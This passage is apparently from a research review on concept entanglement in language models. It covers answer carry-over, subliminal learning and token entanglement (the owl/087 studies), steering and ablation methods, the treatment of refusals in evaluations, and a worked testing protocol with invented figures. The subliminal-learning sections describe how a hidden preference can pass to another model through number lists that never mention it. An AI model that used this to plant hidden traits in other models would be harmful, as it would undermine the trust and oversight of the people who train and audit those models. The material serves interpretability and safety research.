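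### A model's own earlier answers

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) studied how one answer affects the next, using yes-or-no questions instead of estimates. A user might ask "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong wrote the model's first answer for it, making it yes in one version and no in the other, and measured how much the second answer changed. The two versions differ in a single token, so nothing else can explain the change.

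The study tested 22 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 3,600 pairs of questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. Each model was prompted to answer as a member of the public taking a survey. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Average change in the probability of a second yes | Pairs in which a first yes made a second yes more likely |
|---|---|---|
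| Qwen3-0.6B | 71 points | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17 points | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 points | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 points | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 points | 36% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7 points | 47% |

The smallest Qwen3 model nearly always repeated its first answer, whereas in Llama 3.1 8B a first yes usually made a second less likely. The wording of the instructions can also reverse the effect. When Armstrong told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that it was a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of pairs in which a first yes made a second more likely rose from 12 to 81 percent.

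Some carry-over between answers is reasonable. Someone who has just called chess a sport may be using a broad definition of sport, which could affect whether they call it a game. But sensible inferences about chess should not depend on whether the model is playing a survey respondent or an assistant.

Armstrong also traced the effect to a direction in the hidden state that separates a yes from a no in the first answer. Ablating this direction left at most 17 percent of the effect in any model, while ablating a random direction left at least 75 percent. The direction is much the same for all topics, from chess to politicians, so it probably has more to do with the words "yes" and "no" than with particular concepts. Ablating it also changed some answers to questions asked on their own. In Qwen3-1.7B, even the gentlest version of the ablation flipped 40 percent of these answers. The direction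 therefore seems to encode part of the model's general tendency to say yes or no, and most of the carry-over is not concept entanglement.

None of these tests includes a numerical version of this experiment, and Armstrong turned reasoning off in the Qwen3 models that offer it. Carry-over could still affect ratings, because Cho and colleagues had models score ten sentences at a time and one score could have influenced the next. They shuffled the batches, so such influence should mostly add noise rather than create a link between morality and grammar.

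### Why an owl might be linked to 087

Some models seem to link a preference for owls with the number 087, although the two have no obvious connection in meaning. The evidence comes from research on subliminal learning. Anthropic describes an experiment in which a model instructed to love owls produced lists of numbers that never mentioned owls. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls.

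Zur and colleagues offered an explanation in 2025, which they call token entanglement. It depends on how a model chooses its next token. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector, a fixed list of numbers, and the model scores a token by multiplying its output vector with the final hidden state and adding up the results:

score of token t = u_t · h

The model then converts the scores to probabilities. A typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, but the hidden state has only a few thousand dimensions, so the tokens' output vectors can't all be at right angles. If the vectors for "owl" and "087" point in partly the same direction, moving the hidden state toward "owl" also raises the score of "087".

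In this invented example, the hidden state has two dimensions and moves two units along the vector for "owl".

| Token | Output vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| owl | (1.0, 0.0) | +2.0 |
| 087 | (0.3, 0.9) | +0.6 |
| 512 | (−0.1, 1.0) | −0.2 |

Raising the score of "087" by 0.6 makes it about 1.8 times as likely relative to a token whose score stays the same. On this account, a model with a preference for owls writes "087" slightly too often, and training a model to write "087" more often makes it slightly more likely to say "owl".

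Zur and colleagues then tried to get the same result without training, by putting the number in the prompt. According to Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers*, they told Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to love the number 087 and asked for its favourite animal. The probability of "owl" rose from 1 percent, enough to put it among the five most likely answers. The effect varied widely between pairs of animals and numbers. With the number 23, the probability of "cat" rose from 1 to 90 percent.

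### Doubts about token entanglement

The prompt experiment shows that a number can affect which animal the model chooses, but not that overlapping output vectors are the reason. A number in the prompt passes through every layer of the model before it affects the answer, and any of those layers could link it to an animal. Some links may also come from the training text. For example, text about aircraft might explain the link between 747 and eagles, another of Zur and colleagues' pairs.

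Lack of space does not fully explain the overlap either, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to each other. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3.1 8B, the typical cosine similarity between two random vectors is about 0.016. Any substantial overlap between "owl" and "087" would have to come from training.

A smaller Llama model gave similar results. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 1B before and after instruction tuning. Owls, eagles, wolves and bears were linked with numbers only after tuning, although tuning doesn't change the number of dimensions. Cats, dogs, dolphins and elephants weren't linked with numbers in either version. Cats had the strongest result in Qwen2.5, so a pair that is entangled in one model may not be entangled in another.

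Selecting the numbers whose scores rise most can also make their link to an animal look stronger than it is. A prompt about loving the animal may raise or lower the scores of all numbers together, and the numbers with the largest increases will stand out even if they differ from the rest only by chance. Testing every number avoids this problem.

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) tested whether links between animals and numbers work in both directions, using 18 animals and all 1,110 numbers of up to three digits that are single tokens in Llama 3.1. If they do, the numbers that become likely under a prompt to love owls should also make "owl" likely. The average correlation between the two directions was only 0.11 in the 8B model and 0.08 in the 70B model.

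Similarity between output vectors explained little of the effect. In the 8B model, the similarity between an animal's vector and a number's had an average correlation of 0.19 with how likely the number made the animal, which corresponds to about 4 percent of the variation. In the 70B model, the average correlation was 0.11, or about 1 percent of the variation. Overlapping vectors may contribute, but most of the differences between numbers must come from something else.

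Velmurugan also traced when the number takes effect. He ran the model with two different numbers, copied the hidden state at the point where the answer begins from one run into the other, and checked which number the final answer followed. On a scale where 1 would be complete control, the state copied halfway through the 8B model had a coefficient of 0.04, or almost no control, compared with 0.77 halfway through the 70B model. In the larger model, the hidden state therefore carries much of the number's influence long before the model uses the output vectors.

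The scoring method matters when a model splits numbers into several tokens. Velmurugan found no positive link between animals and three-digit numbers in Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, which read each digit separately. Averaging the scores per digit and mixing numbers of different lengths produced correlations of 0.10 and 0.23, but these came from the differences in length and disappeared when only numbers of the same length were compared. Both models are much smaller than the Qwen2.5 7B model that Zur and colleagues used, so this result doesn't refute their examples.

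Evidence from training gives more support to the idea of overlapping vectors. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an intervention on Pythia-6.9B in an artificial training setup. The hidden preference leaked into the trained model at a rate of 0.50 with the original output vector, but not at all with a vector at right angles to its neighbours. In the more usual setup with lists of numbers, the overlap also had a causal effect but was not the main cause. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* found that overlap predicted which answer letters a hidden preference would favour most in Qwen2.5 7B.

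Other causes matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that small changes to the context can greatly alter the strength of subliminal learning, and that training without the usual chat format removes it. Velmurugan also cites Schrodi and colleagues, who argue that token entanglement is not necessary for a preference to pass from one model to another.

This evidence bears only indirectly on quantity questions. The experiments mostly ask for a favourite animal, and none tests whether mentioning owls changes a model's answer about a population or a distance. Any such effect would probably be small, because the numbers that became more likely under Zur and colleagues' prompts usually still had low probabilities. The best-known of these numbers, 087, also starts with a zero, which models rarely write at the start of a quantity.

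## How to test for entanglement, and what each test proves

A pair of prompts is enough to test whether mentioning owls shifts a model's population figures. Finding out why requires other methods, most of which need access to the model's hidden states. Each method in the table supports a different claim.

| Method | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open | Needs internals |
|---|---|---|---|
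| Paired prompts that differ in one cue | The cue shifts the answer | Which part of the cue matters, and why | No |
| Balanced sets of questions | Answers depend on the cue, apart from other measured cues | Differences that nobody measured | No |
| Similarity judgments | The model associates two properties | Whether the association distorts answers | No |
| Probes | The hidden state contains information about both properties | Whether the model uses it | Yes |
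| Attribution | A component may contribute to the answer | Whether the estimate is right | Yes |
| Ablation | The component contributes to the answer | What it represents, and what else it does | Yes |
| Steering | Moving the hidden state along a direction can change the answer | Whether ordinary questions move it that far | Yes |

Paired prompts give the best evidence that a cue causes a shift, because the tester changes only the cue. The leak rate applies the same idea to answers that have no correct value. But a prompt can't change some cues, such as how famous the Nile is, so researchers studying fame have to compare different rivers and balance the other known cues. Partial correlation similarly adjusts probe results for other known cues.

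Steering can push the hidden state further than any ordinary question would, while ablation tests whether a direction matters at its ordinary strength. However, an ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because if two components each produce the shift on their own, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. Researchers also can't tell from an ablation what they have removed, which was the main doubt about the Bible-verse neurons.

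### Testing several concepts at once

Researchers often look for one concept at a time, which makes it easy to miss what else a direction does. Mueller and colleagues designed their experiment, which they presented at the language-processing conference ACL in July 2026, to measure this. They worked mostly with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a longer list of numbers called features. For any given text, most features should be zero. The hope is that each feature will correspond to one concept, which single neurons often do not. In its basic form, a sparse autoencoder does two calculations:

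features: f = ReLU(A·h + a)

reconstructed hidden state: ĥ = B·f + b

Here h is the hidden state, A and B are tables of weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

(error in reconstructing h) + λ × (sum of the features)

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

Mueller and colleagues generated sentences from a grammar that labelled each one by voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is active, present, positive and about science. They could also make two concepts, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together more often. They trained autoencoders of several designs on the hidden states that Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B produced for 382,459 of these sentences, and trained probes for comparison.

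Without any steering, the features looked well separated, because most of them helped to predict only one concept. But each concept was spread over several features, and predictions generally kept improving until about ten features were used. Probes identified the concepts better than the autoencoders did until the correlation between two concepts in the training sentences reached about 0.9. Some real attributes, such as birth year and the start of a career, are more strongly correlated than that.

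The researchers then steered the best feature for each concept by setting it to five times its highest normal activation. A probe on the last layer measured how much the log-odds of every concept changed. From these changes they calculated a selectivity score:

selectivity = (change in the intended concept) / (sum of the changes in all other concepts)

Both parts treat increases and decreases the same way. The table gives average scores for autoencoders trained on sentences in which science and positive sentiment were only weakly correlated.

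| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic design | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Top-K, which keeps only the largest features | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Sparse shift, trained on differences between pairs of sentences | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A score of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. That total covers many labels. For positive sentiment, it covers eight (two voices, two tenses and four subject areas), so the average side effect would be half the size of the intended one. Even the most selective feature scored only 1.29, so its side effects added up to more than three quarters of its intended effect.

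The formulas suggest how a feature can respond to one concept and change several. The weights in A determine what the feature responds to, while those in B determine how the hidden state changes when someone steers the feature. A feature might respond only to sentiment, yet push the hidden state partly toward science. Later layers could spread the change further. Mueller and colleagues did not establish which of these happened. They connect their result with work by Arad and colleagues, who found almost no overlap between the features that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output.

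Interactions between features were not the cause. Suppose steering the sentiment feature raises the log-odds of science by 1, and steering the science feature raises them by 4. If steering both raises them by exactly 5, the features don't interact, but the sentiment feature still affects science. Mueller and colleagues found that the effects added almost perfectly, with an explained variance of at least 0.98. This was close to guaranteed for the sparse shift autoencoders because they were trained on the last layer, where the linear probe was also applied, so no later computation could make the two effects interact. The result is more informative for the other autoencoders, which were trained on a middle layer.

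Choosing features by attribution instead gave larger effects but slightly lower selectivity, probably because attribution favours features with strong effects and does not account for side effects.

To show that they have isolated population from area, researchers would therefore have to steer or ablate the population direction and check the model's answers about area, elevation and other attributes. Finding different directions with two probes is not enough. The size of the side effects is hard to predict from this experiment, because it used two small models, artificial sentences and very strong steering, and tested no concepts that were quantities.

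### Recursive feature machines

The result of a steering test also depends on how researchers find the direction. In February 2026, Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues published a method in *Science* that finds directions with an algorithm called a recursive feature machine. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, they looked for 512 concepts, including fears, moods, places and personas. To find "conspiracy theorist", they compared a model's hidden states on 100 prompts about conspiracies with those on 100 unrelated prompts.

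The algorithm works in rounds:

1. It fits a predictor that estimates from a hidden state whether the prompt contains the concept. The predictor bases its estimate on how similar the hidden state is to those in the training examples.
2. For each training example, it calculates the gradient g, which shows how the prediction responds to a small change in each number of the hidden state.
3. It multiplies each gradient by itself to form a table of products, g·gᵀ, and averages these tables into a single table, M.
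4. It fits the predictor again, using M to give more weight to differences along the directions that mattered most, and repeats the process.

The concept's direction is the main eigenvector of the final M, the direction along which the prediction changes most overall. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) explains that an eigenvector has no natural sign, so researchers choose the sign that makes higher values go with the concept.

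Multiplying each gradient by itself keeps opposite slopes from canceling out when a prediction rises and then falls. If the gradient along one direction is 2 for half of the examples and −2 for the other half, the average gradient is zero and the direction seems irrelevant. The average of the squares is 4, so the direction still shows up in M. A difference between two averages, like the one Cho and colleagues used for morality, can miss this pattern.

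According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, researchers needed less than a minute on one graphics processor and fewer than 500 examples to find and steer a concept. They used open models such as Llama and DeepSeek, and could not test the method on closed models such as Claude.

An earlier version of the paper, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), tested steering on numerical ratings. The researchers trained the algorithm on Amazon reviews with their star ratings, then had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B review "average" versions of 100 items. As they increased the steering, the average rating rose gradually from very low to very high. This suggests that a direction can represent the degree of something, not just its presence. But they measured only the ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether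 the direction affected anything else.

Other examples in the paper suggest that side effects depend on the method used to find the steering direction. The team steered Llama toward Cam Newton, an American football player, and asked what Newton was known for. With the direction from the recursive feature machine, the answer described a football career. With one from linear regression, the answer credited Newton with both the laws of motion and the invention of baseball. However, these are only a few selected answers.

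The paper also points out that the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for steering it. In a made-up example, the hidden states for famous and obscure lakes differ by 4 in one number and by 1 in another. The first number also varies widely for other reasons, but the second hardly does. A detector would therefore rely mainly on the second number, while making an obscure lake's hidden state resemble a famous one's would mostly require changing the first.

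A failed steering test is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) returned to the same 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. When they read every hidden state at one fixed token near the end of the prompt, as the earlier work had done, they could steer 49.3 percent of the concepts, averaged over the five classes. When they instead chose, at each layer, the token that paid most attention to the words introducing the concept, the figure rose to 78.2 percent. For fears, switching from one fixed token to another raised the share they could steer from about 10 to about 75 percent. With two further changes, they steered about 95 percent of all the concepts.

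A researcher who tries many tokens, layers and strengths also needs to test the chosen setting on new examples.

### Separating refusals from mistakes

Models sometimes refuse to answer or reply in the wrong format, and counting these replies as mistakes can create an apparent shift. Suppose we ask a model 80 questions with a misleading association and 80 without one. If it refuses ten of the first group and two of the second but answers the rest correctly, it scores 87.5 and 97.5 percent, although the association never led to a wrong answer.

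*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) analyses refusals separately. It adapts the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much harder people find it to sort words when the categories go against a stereotype. For a word like "salary", the model might have to choose between "Male + Career" and "Female + Family" in one condition, and between "Female + Career" and "Male + Family" in the other. The right choice is always the pairing that contains "Career", so if switching the genders changes the model's accuracy, gender has affected a judgment about careers. This is concept entanglement, although the answer isn't a quantity.

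Their analysis has two stages. The same kind of equation first predicts whether the model gives a valid answer, and then whether a valid answer is right:

log-odds = constant + (effects of condition, model and topic) + (effect of the word)

The effects of condition, model and topic can combine, so the stereotype may matter for one model and not for another. The effect of the word allows some words to be harder than others, which keeps a few odd words from dominating the result. The amount of interference is the difference in accuracy on valid answers:

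ΔP = P(right, stereotypical pairings) − P(right, reversed pairings)

| Model | Gender and career | Gender and science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6 points (2.6 to 17.3) | 2.0 points (0.3 to 5.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 points (0.2 to 4.9) | 0.2 points (−0.2 to 1.1) |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 points (−0.3 to 1.7) | 0.1 points (−0.3 to 0.7) |

The ranges are 95 percent credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95 percent probability if the statistical model is right. They are wide for Claude because each condition had only 80 trials, so 8.6 points corresponds to about seven answers. To check that the effect wasn't due to chance, Cohen and Kincaid shuffled the labels of the two conditions and repeated the analysis. Claude's effect for careers fell to about 0.4 points.

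GPT-5 gave valid answers in 93.8 percent of trials, but the statistical model's estimate is about 98 percent. The estimate is probably higher because it describes a typical word, while a few words caused many of the invalid answers. With the spread between words that Cohen and Kincaid report, a rate of 98.4 percent for a typical word would give an average of about 93.5 percent. The interference figures may also describe a typical word rather than the average over all words, so the raw accuracies would help too.

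Ignoring invalid answers can bias the results. If a model refused mainly the hardest questions in one condition, its accuracy there would look too high. That is unlikely here, because GPT-5 gave 75 valid answers out of 80 in every condition and the other models almost never failed to answer.

Cohen and Kincaid suggest that safety training may explain the differences between models, but their design can't test this. Another possibility is that they used default settings, under which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before answering and Claude Sonnet 4 does not. All three models date from 2025, and the study includes none of their successors.

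The framework would also work for quantity questions. The first stage would stay the same, but the second would predict the size of the number instead of whether the answer is right.

### A protocol for one new question

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a lake's fame inflates the depth that a model states. Every figure in this example is invented.

The tester first collects lakes with well-measured maximum depths and uses page views as a rough measure of fame. They then pair lakes that have nearly the same depth but very different numbers of views. The paired lakes should also be similar in area and region, because large lakes tend to be better known. Before asking the model anything, the tester sets aside half the pairs for a final check.

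Next, the tester checks which depths the model gives accurately by asking for each one in several plain wordings, with the unit stated. A lake goes into the main analysis if the answers are consistently close to its true depth. The tester analyses the other lakes separately, because fame may be a sensible basis for guessing a depth the model hasn't learned. The test may miss the strongest cases of entanglement, because a lake whose fame inflates every answer will be left out of the main analysis even if the model has learned its true depth.

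For each known lake, the tester then writes one prompt adding that the lake is among the most photographed in its country, and another adding that few people outside the district have heard of it. These cues contain no numbers, which rules out anchoring. In a control pair, the tester makes the same claims about a singer. If the control cues shift the model's depth estimate just as much, the cause is the mention of fame, not the lake's own fame. The tester uses several wordings of each cue so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase.

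Added sentences can't change what the model learned about a lake in training, so the tester also needs the matched pairs. These test whether the model overstates the famous lake's depth more than the obscure one's. An effect in both tests would be much more convincing than an effect in one.

To measure the shift from the sentences, the tester records non-answers separately and then calculates for each lake

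shift = ln(stated depth with the fame sentence / stated depth with the obscurity sentence)

The logarithm puts shallow and deep lakes on the same scale, and for small values the shift is roughly a percentage. If the shifts of individual lakes have a standard deviation of 0.20, the number of lakes needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting an average shift of 0.05 is about

(2.8 × 0.20 / 0.05)² ≈ 125

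The 2.8 comes from that 80 percent chance and the usual 5 percent significance level. Asking about the same ten lakes a thousand times would not help, because the result would still depend on those ten lakes. With 125 lakes and an average shift of 0.06, the standard error is 0.20/√125 ≈ 0.018 and the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.025 to 0.095, so the fame sentence makes the stated depths about 2.5 to 10 percent larger. As a check, the tester can randomly swap the two labels within each lake thousands of times and count how often the average shift is at least as large as the real one.

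### Finding the cause

The tests so far work on closed models, but probing, attribution, ablation and steering do not. Studying an open model from the same company can help form a hypothesis about a closed one, but the two may work differently.

With an open model, the tester can look for a fame direction by comparing hidden states for famous and obscure castles, writers and rivers. Leaving out lakes makes it less likely that the direction also captures depth. The tester then uses a probe to check whether the direction distinguishes famous lakes from obscure ones, and attribution to help choose the layers where the direction seems to affect the answer.

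The tester removes the fame direction at those layers and measures the shift again. The usual control, removing a random direction, can be too weak because a hidden state typically extends so little along a random direction that removing it changes almost nothing. A fairer control changes the hidden state in a random direction by as much as removing fame does. Another removes an equally large component along the direction for an unrelated concept, such as the lake's continent.

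| Change to the hidden state (invented figures) | Shift from the fame sentence | Depths still correct | Areas still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 90% | 88% |
| Fame removed | 1% | 89% | 87% |
| Random change of the same size | 6% | 88% | 87% |
| Continent removed | 5% | 88% | 86% |

These results would support the claim that the fame direction causes most of the shift. If removing that direction had also cut the share of correct depths to 40 percent, the shift might have disappeared only because the model could no longer recall depths. The column for areas shows whether the removal has wider side effects, and a thorough test would include more attributes.

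A tester can also check for entanglement by steering the model's representations of lakes. If fame and depth are entangled, shifting obscure lakes toward fame should increase their stated depths, and shifting famous lakes toward obscurity should reduce them. The shifts should stay within the range of fame found among real lakes.

Finally, the tester repeats the main measurements on the lakes set aside at the start. The wordings, direction, layers and strength must stay unchanged. If the tester adjusts any of them after seeing the new results, the check needs another set of lakes. When the model reasons before answering, the tester should run the protocol with reasoning on and off. The tester should also apply the ablation to both the question and the written reasoning, since the model could reintroduce fame while it reasons.
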